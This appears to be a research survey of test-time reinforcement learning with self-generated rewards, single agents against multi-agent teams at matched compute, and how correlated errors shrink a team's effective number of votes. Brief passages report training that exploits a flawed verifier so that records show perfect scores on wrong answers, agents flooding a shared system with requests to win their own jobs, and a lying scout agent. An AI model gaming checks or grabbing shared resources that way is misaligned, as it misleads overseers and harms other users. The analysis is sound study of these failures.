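*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect training and sampling to reinforce each other. In its simplified model, the share of problems left unsolved after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-\beta}$, and more training data raises the exponent $\beta$ up to a limit set by the problems. If training raises the exponent from ¼ to ½, cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts instead of 10,000. Levi therefore recommends putting resources into training until the exponent stops rising, and into attempts after that. However,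 the theory assumes the learner is trained on given answers rather than on rewards for its own samples, so it leaves out the process by which rare solutions disappear.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

Zuo and colleagues tried the loop without an answer key. For each question, their method draws 64 samples, treats the majority vote as the correct answer, and rewards the samples that agree with it. They call this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves.

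Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It also rose on benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. On GPQA Diamond, where voting does little for small models, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

More surprisingly, after training, the average sample was right more often than the majority vote had been before. Voting with a fixed model can't score higher than the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Training can change those answers, because what the model learns from questions where the majority was right can carry over to other questions.

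Zuo and colleagues give another reason, which is weaker than it sounds. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This was possible because the samples gave so many different answers. If the vote picks a wrong answer found in 17% of samples, and 5% of samples are correct, the remaining 78% rightly get no reward, but every sample that does get one is wrong.

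Some of the improvement probably came from fixing problems with the output, such as excessive length. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 22% of the hardest, a suspiciously small difference. After training on the easiest problems, its average answer to them fell from 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, to 624, and its accuracy rose to 71%. On the hardest problems, the same method raised accuracy only to 39%.

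If the most common answer is wrong and remains wrong throughout training, training on it does more damage than voting. In the earlier problem, 40% of samples share one wrong answer and 30% are correct. If each round of training doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote, and the wrong answer wins every time, the correct answer's share falls from 30% to 0.07% after ten rounds. Coverage with 64 samples falls from nearly 100% to about 5%. A vote without training would also have returned the wrong answer, but it would have left the correct one among the samples for a better verifier to find. If a verifier had rewarded the correct answer instead, the same ten rounds would have raised that answer's share to 99.8%.

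Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for questions with two possible answers, taking more votes per question removes only the random errors in majority-vote rewards. It does not remove the errors that occur when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so these errors are most common on the questions where the model most needs help.

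He and colleagues tested several rewards that a model can derive from its own output, including votes and measures of confidence. With every reward, performance rose and then fell. How soon it fell depended mostly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and hardly on the details of the method. However, performance did not collapse when the training set was small, which may be why the method worked on AIME's 30 questions.

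### What the loop needs from its verifier

The verifier has to supply information that the model's own samples don't contain. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that generate their own training material and finds that each still depends on a fixed reference. STaR, an early system of this kind, uses known answers, and Absolute Zero runs code in a Python interpreter. Early evidence from He and colleagues suggests that tasks that are easier to check than to solve can also provide such a reference, since training on them kept improving the model without a later collapse.

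Training with a verifier also requires problems that the model solves only some of the time, because it gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves and has nothing to improve on those it always solves. Li and colleagues therefore treat difficulty as relative to the particular model, and one training method they describe discards every group of samples that is all right or all wrong.

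The harm done by a verifier's wrong acceptances depends on whether they are random or consistent. Consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a model that after each round of training exactly reproduces the mix of accepted samples. If the model starts at 1% correct, it will be at 17% after one round, which is also the limit for resampling with that verifier. If the wrong acceptances are random, so that every wrong answer has a 5% chance each time, the next two rounds bring it to 80% and 99%. Training can then pass the limit that more samples can't, because the verifier still accepts correct answers 20 times as often as wrong ones.

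If the verifier instead always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, perhaps because a test suite never tries negative numbers, the model stays at 17% accuracy. By then it produces only answers that pass, so the verifier accepts 100% of its wrong answers, up from 5%. The training record would show a perfect score even though five out of six answers were wrong, and only a different check could reveal the error.

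## Does a team of agents beat one agent given the same computing budget?

In most comparisons at equal budgets, one agent does about as well as a team or better. Teams tend to win when the work divides into separate parts, or when it is so long or messy that one agent would lose track of it.

### Why the budgets have to match

Teams usually use more tokens than single agents, so a team's higher score may only show that more computation helps. Claude Research, Anthropic's multi-agent system for answering complex questions from the web, outscored a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test. But Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that it also used 3.75 times as many tokens.

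Sometimes the extra tokens don't improve performance. On a test of decisions for a simulated Mars rover, a team built on GPT-5.5 used an average of 3,160 tokens per task, compared with 548 for one agent. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (2026) reports that the team's overall score was no better than the single agent's.

The extra cost is easy to underestimate. In a debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate samples would use the same number of tokens. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and each agent reads the others' latest answers before every new round, the number is

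$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, with the question making up the rest. The first term covers the answers themselves and the second covers reading other agents' answers. With five agents, two rounds, a 200-token question and 800-token answers, $k$ is 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26. A fair opponent for this debate is therefore a vote among 26 samples, although the gap in money is smaller because reading a token usually costs less than writing one.

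A comparison in which the team uses more compute is still informative if the other method does as well, because it shows that the team's extra compute was wasted. But if the team does better, the extra tokens may be the whole reason.

In a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, single answers were right 67.0% of the time across 14 model-benchmark pairs, and two-round debates among five agents were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among the debaters' opening answers, before any of them had read the others, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion used more computing and made the result worse.

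The same pattern appears in the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat repeated sampling. Against baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they did better in only one of the nine studies.

### Divisible and sequential work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

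- In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without communicating.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another and try to reach agreement.
- In a hybrid team, there is a coordinator, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The experiment covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Prompts and tools stayed the same across arrangements. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives these average success rates:

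| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 51% |
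| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 35% |

The centralised team scored 80.8% higher than one agent on Finance Agent, and the independent team scored 70.0% lower on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Records of the runs show the reasons for the two extremes. In PlanCraft, one agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the item. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the item. On Finance Agent, a single agent worked through its sources one after another and explored too few of them. A team could assign news, company filings and business operations to different agents and have a coordinator combine their findings.

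In this experiment, a program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the independent team's poor results aren't evidence against majority voting.

The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but they also report that one agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralised team, with nearly the same overall success rate. Both figures can be right only if the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured teams, and the results where teams lost are stronger evidence than the results where they won.

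### Is there a point where more agents stop helping?

Kim and colleagues found that a single agent's performance best predicted whether a team would help. When the single agent's accuracy was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. One reason is that a team has to spend some of its computing budget on coordination, even when a single agent already succeeds 90% of the time and leaves at most ten percentage points to gain.

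The figure of 45% comes from a statistical model fitted to all the configurations. In that model, the main effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,z$$

where $z$ is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative at $z=0.17$, or about 45% accuracy. This crossing point is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the crossing anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

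The 45% threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each configuration had only 20 tasks, so luck could produce some of the agreement. If a single agent happens to do well on those 20, its score is more likely to pass 45%, and a team is more likely to score lower than the agent, even if the two are equally good. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and don't claim that it holds universally.

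The statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an earlier version, which covered four benchmarks and explained 51% of the variation. The drop after two more benchmarks were added is a reason for caution about applying the 45% rule to new kinds of work.

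Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of debate in which a threshold arises for another reason. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $a$, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents is right before the round, the change is

$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b$$

Accuracy rises after a round only if the agents' starting accuracy, $p$, is below $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the probability that a wrong agent switches to the correct answer and $b$ is the probability that a correct agent switches to a wrong one. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 83%, because many more of them start out correct and can switch to a wrong answer. Real agents also react to how many others disagree with them, which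 this model leaves out.

The 45% rule implies that as models improve, teams help on fewer of today's tasks. The strongest models in the experiment included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models score above 45% on much harder tasks. Teams of these newer models may still help on tasks that a single agent usually fails.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Independent teams cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent, because one agent alone failed 53% of the time, which would put the teams' failure rate above 100%.

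The measure is the researchers' estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's records, with a single agent counting as 1. Wrong final results can be compared separately by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.01.

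A coordinator can stop an error before other agents build on it, which would explain why centralised teams have lower error amplification. But differences in amplification didn't predict success once the statistical model included the teams' other properties. These differences mattered more where the single agent was already accurate.

Coordination also takes up more of the budget as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their data in which the total number of turns rises roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns. With a fixed budget, that leaves each agent much less for reasoning. They tested teams of up to nine agents, and the best size depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did best with seven.

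Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that accuracy rose and then fell as they added copies of one model to a discussion. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The peak remained when they padded the shorter discussions with filler text to make every version the same length, which suggests that long context wasn't the only cause of the decline. But the test had 17 questions, each asked three times, so the scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, which is weak evidence for an ideal team size.

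### What gets lost in messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has read and worked out, and $M$ the messages that a team would write from that material. A result called the data processing inequality then says that

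$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has $C$ could write the same messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them, so its best possible accuracy is at least as high. This is a formal version of the older argument that one fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context and that the team has no information the single agent lacks. A team whose members hold different documents can gain by talking if they mention the relevant facts.

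Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two question sets. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next.

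| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, since that is too few for the models to reason usefully. At 10,000 tokens, debate and the single agent were almost equally accurate, though debate was three points ahead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set. But the single agent reached similar accuracy while generally using fewer of the tokens it was allowed.

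Tran and Kiela compared results question by question and found that the two approaches failed in different ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent answered 124 of the harder questions correctly, and only the sequential team answered another 72 correctly. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed. More often, the team drifted away from the question.

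*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reached a similar result, measuring the computing budget in model calls. With the same number of calls, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the single agent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). In a separate comparison, the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, and both scored 73.9%.

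### When one agent loses track

The mathematical argument for a single agent weakens when the agent can't use its context well. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random tokens. With 30% replaced, the single agent was ahead of the sequential team, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. Breaking the question into steps seems to help a model separate useful information from noise. But the single agent stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, so a cluttered context doesn't always favour a team.

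A related problem is that long tasks fill an agent's context with its own earlier work. Epoch AI points out that an agent doing five independent subtasks in a row still has the first four in its context when it reaches the fifth. If each takes 20,000 tokens, the last subtask begins with 80,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. Five separate agents would each start without that text. They would also need less memory and computation per token, which a simple token count doesn't measure.

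The clearest win for a team at a matched budget comes from a task of this kind. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote fast programs for graphics processors, a job that can take days of trial and error. For one such program, part of running the language model DeepSeek-V3, a single agent's version ran at 0.51 times the speed of an expert-written one. A team that a supervisor kept reorganising reached 0.74 times the expert version's speed with the same number of tokens, and about 1.2 times with a larger budget.

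Single agents often gave up on the fastest hardware instructions after repeated errors, then spent most of their budget improving an easier design that could never be as fast. The supervisor watched for such dead ends. At one point, it assigned one agent to the failing component and barred another from working on it. The first agent failed, but the second made the program 44% faster. Later, the supervisor noticed that three teams had ignored a good suggestion because it was buried in an old report, so it added an agent to collect the findings in one place.

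Team size alone can't explain this result. A team with four fixed roles reached only 0.55 times the expert speed, even with a newer model. Some of the supervisor's successful teams had only one working agent, so much of the gain may have come from fresh starts, good notes and having a supervisor to notice dead ends. Cao and colleagues also ran each method only twice and reported the better result.

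### Debate against voting

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) was the only study in the audit that favoured teams. It tested debate, majority voting and mixture-of-agents with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer a question, further copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a final copy combines the results.

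| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
| Majority vote among 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate among four agents | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents with five copies and four layers | 71.4% |

With comparable amounts of compute, up to about 20 times what one answer requires, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. Having one model repeatedly revise its own answer gave worse results than a single answer, so whether more compute helps one agent depends on how the agent uses it.

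Debate's 1.3-point lead could be chance. With 1,000 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Every method answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to make debate's lead convincing. The table also compares the best version of each method, and the team methods had more settings to try, so they had more chances to get a high score by luck. Mixture-of-agents has a larger lead, which is harder to explain by chance.

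On the same benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that neither team method beat voting when each used the same number of tokens, and debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting. The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure computing differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, including the time to move the model's parameters through memory. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one, so measuring time favours methods that do a lot of reading.

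Any gain from mixture-of-agents over voting is modest. Wunderlich and colleagues also found that a larger model answering once can be more efficient than a smaller model using any of these methods heavily.

### Sharing work on proofs and software flaws

Agents that share their progress can use a large budget better than agents that each start from nothing. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a program together with a Lean proof that the program is correct. The system splits the proof into smaller goals and gives them to separate agents. If an agent concludes that its goal is impossible to prove, the system changes the program and keeps the finished proofs that still apply.

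To see how long sharing remained useful, the researchers ran GPT-5 on a set of programming tasks called Clever. They compared one copy of the whole system with two separate copies that split the same number of model calls. One copy did better up to about 1,200 calls. For a single agent that repeatedly revised its own work, splitting the calls between two separate attempts became better once the total passed just 22.

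This shows that the team can make productive use of a long run, but it doesn't show that the team beats single agents. In the direct comparison, single agents won with three of the four models:

| Model | Clever, single agents | Clever, team | Verina, single agents | Verina, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 57.8% | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 41.0% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
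| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 46.6% | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.8% | 34.2% | 55.6% | 57.7% |

On Verina, a second set of programming tasks, the single-agent method made 16 separate attempts at each task, with up to 32 turns per attempt, or at most 512 turns. The team could use up to 128 agents with eight turns each, or at most 1,024 turns. Lean could identify a successful attempt among the 16, so extra attempts could help even if the single agents didn't communicate.

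The team approach looks more useful on larger proofs. With Claude Opus 4.5, it used 357 agents to verify Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to prove correct. However, the researchers had already made the main division by hand, splitting the algorithm into three parts.

Searching for software flaws is easier to divide among agents, because one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

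The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the team's finds were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token, although halving the team's total still leaves it somewhat ahead, at about five flaws per million. The experiment doesn't show how the independent agents would have done if they too could have chosen where to look.

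The team and the independent agents found only 12 of the same flaws. The team therefore missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Running both would have found 275 flaws.

### Training agents to cooperate

Agents find it much harder to share work when one agent's part depends on another's. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job.

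Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for 12 hours. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but merged few because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked extensively on shared files. All the games were poor, even those made by the teams that coordinated better.

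Neither instructions about roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference to the games. The differences between models were much larger, which suggests that training matters more than how the team is organised. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that developers would stop writing rules for teams by hand and instead have models learn through trial and error when to create helpers and how to divide the work. It also expects that most economically important tasks can be divided this way, but offers no measurement to support that.

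The Chinese company Moonshot has taken this approach with Kimi K2.5. It used reinforcement learning to train the system's coordinator to choose among actions that include creating a helper. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the system can use up to 100 helpers and 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, can use up to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps.

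These figures show how large the teams can get, but not whether they beat one agent with the same number of tokens. Kim, Tran, Wunderlich and their colleagues ran equal-budget experiments, but they organised their teams through prompts and fixed procedures, so their results can't settle the question either. A coordinator that has learned when not to create a helper might avoid much of the waste they found.

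## How many independent opinions does a team of copies supply?

In most measurements so far, a team of language models supplies only about as much evidence as one to four independent agents, even if the team has thirty members. Agents that share training, instructions or messages tend to make the same mistakes, so an extra vote often adds little.

### The effective number

Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Bay and Yearick trace the standard correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

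Suppose $n$ agents have the same error rate, and score each agent 1 if it is wrong about a question and 0 if it is right. Call the variance of one agent's score $v$. If the agents err independently, the variance of their average score is $v/n$. If every pair of agents has errors with correlation $\rho$, each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs adds a covariance of $\rho v$, and the variance of the average becomes

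$$\frac{nv+n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2}=\frac{v}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average would vary by the same amount:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so even a weak correlation matters in a very large team:

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
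| 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 23 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Limit | 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The effective number measures how much an average varies, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on how good the agents are and which of them fail together.

### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer.

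The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When one model was wrong about a pair, another was also wrong roughly 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors had been independent.

The models were right 68% of the time on average. Kohli calculates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that model required an answer key. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped.

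Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, which could lead any group of judges to make the same mistakes. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent votes on these tasks. That comparison favours people because their majority defined the correct answer.

Larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of task and found that they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the errors were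 far from random, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Samples from one model and votes from several

The formula is easy to misapply to repeated samples. Bay and Yearick pooled one small model's samples over 500 mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.40, about the same as between Kohli's nine models. Nearly all of this correlation arises because some problems are harder than others, so two attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result. With the problem held fixed, the correlation was 0.0007. Using the pooled figure in the formula would wrongly count 256 samples of a problem as only two and a half independent ones.

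Repeated samples on a fixed problem are therefore independent draws, and the model's most common answer limits what a vote among them can achieve. The 0.40 matters to someone estimating a model's benchmark score, who would learn more from new problems than from more samples of old ones.

Adding a different model helps when it gets right what the others get wrong. Kohli's judges ran at temperature zero, so asking the same judge again would have changed almost nothing, and only other models could have outvoted its mistakes. The correlation of 0.39 means that the others often made the same mistakes. Models from competing companies learn from similar text and go through similar later training, which may be why the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers.

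Agents in a team can also lose their independence while they work. Even if they start from separate samples, they may read the same documents, follow the same instructions and adopt one another's answers.

### When more agents stop adding evidence

In 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope. The more people pulled, the less each of them contributed. In June 2026, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposed a similar law for agents. They assume that the correlation in a team of $N$ agents is $cN^{-\beta}$ and put this into the formula for the effective number:

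$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}=\frac{1}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective number can't exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between zero and one, the effective number keeps growing, roughly as $N^{\beta}/c$. It grows in proportion to team size only if $\beta$ is one or more.

To find $c$ and $\beta$, a researcher runs a small pilot with teams of two, three and five agents on a few hundred questions. For each question, the effective number is $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_a p_a\log_2 p_a$ and $p_a$ is the share of agents giving answer $a$. It equals 1 if all agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and $N$ if all their answers differ. The researcher averages the effective number over the questions and chooses the $c$ and $\beta$ that fit best.

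For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such pilots predicted the effective number in teams of 7 to 30 agents with average errors of 5% to 12%. For teams that mixed the three models, the average error was 27%. The experiments stopped at 30 agents, so they don't show whether the law holds for teams of hundreds.

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with self-correction, in which each agent sees only its own earlier answer before revising it. The table gives the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions, and GSM-Hard contains arithmetic problems with awkward numbers.

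| Test | One agent's accuracy | Debate, effective number | Debate, accuracy | Self-correction, effective number | Self-correction, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 1.12 | 57.9% | 1.21 | 58.7% |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 1.79 | 26.4% | 6.10 | 28.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 1.15 | 31.8% | 1.29 | 31.3% |

When the agents debated, $\beta$ was close to zero on all three tests. According to the fitted law, two agents are enough to reach 90% of the ceiling on MMLU-Hard, and seven are enough on GSM-Hard. The large gain on GSM-Hard came from letting the agents reconsider the problem, since agents that saw only their own work gained at least as much.

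A low effective number can reflect agreement on right answers as well as shared mistakes. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, was right 87% of the time on MMLU-Hard, and five debating copies had an effective number of 1.02. Copies of a perfect model would score exactly 1. The measure can also overstate independence. On GSM-Hard, the self-correcting agents gave many different wrong numbers, which raised their effective number to 6.10. When the effective number is calculated from whether each agent was right or wrong, its ceiling is about 1.4.

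A comparison that accounts for each question's difficulty gives better evidence that debate makes agents less independent. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation between agents' results was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction, and 0.04 when agents read answers to unrelated questions. On GPQA Diamond, all thirty debaters finished with the same wrong answer on 48% of the questions, compared with 35% for self-correction. The two methods were almost equally accurate, but debate removed more of the disagreement that a user might have taken as a warning.

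### Copies make the same choices

Anthropic saw the same tendency in open-ended work. When 30 agents built on the same model began programming a game at the same time, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a team to have each member build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

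A shared branch name does little harm, but if 60% of a research team tried the same idea first, most of the team's early work would be duplication. Copies can also interfere with each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

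These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model.

### When each agent knows something different

Agents with different information should have more to offer one another. Psychologists have tested this in human groups with a task called a hidden profile, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, but the group could identify the right one by combining the facts that only individual members know.

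Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. If they vote before any discussion, all four will choose Ann, because each knows three points for her and only one for Ben. But Ben is the better choice, because the group as a whole knows four points for him and only three for Ann.

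Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed each choice and then voted. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of trials with Claude Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. If each agent had voted by coin toss, a majority would have been right 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

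The reasoning was therefore easy for one agent once it had all the facts. Most groups failed to bring out the private facts and give them enough weight against an apparent consensus. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison with a fully informed single agent to separate failures of discussion from failures of reasoning.

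Every group had the same number of members and the same kind of information, so the jump to 85% came from better members. In this test, how good the members were determined whether a group could use what it collectively knew. If all the facts fit into one agent's context, it is safer to give them all to that agent.

The test is harsher than most teamwork because its designers chose the shared facts to mislead. A coordinator that asked each agent to list everything it knew might do much better, but Anthropic doesn't report trying one. Telling agents to trust one another more could backfire. In a separate test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5, the strongest model, was better both at using a report that came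 from only one agent and at noticing a false one.

### Do varied prompts and mixed models help?

Giving copies different instructions is the easiest way to make their opinions more independent, but it usually helps little by itself. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, giving each kind of team the same number of calls. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and varied the personas (prompts such as "You are an expert mathematician"), the models, or both.

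| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones, voting | Best accuracy, voting | Agents needed, debating | Best accuracy, debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Different personas and models | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

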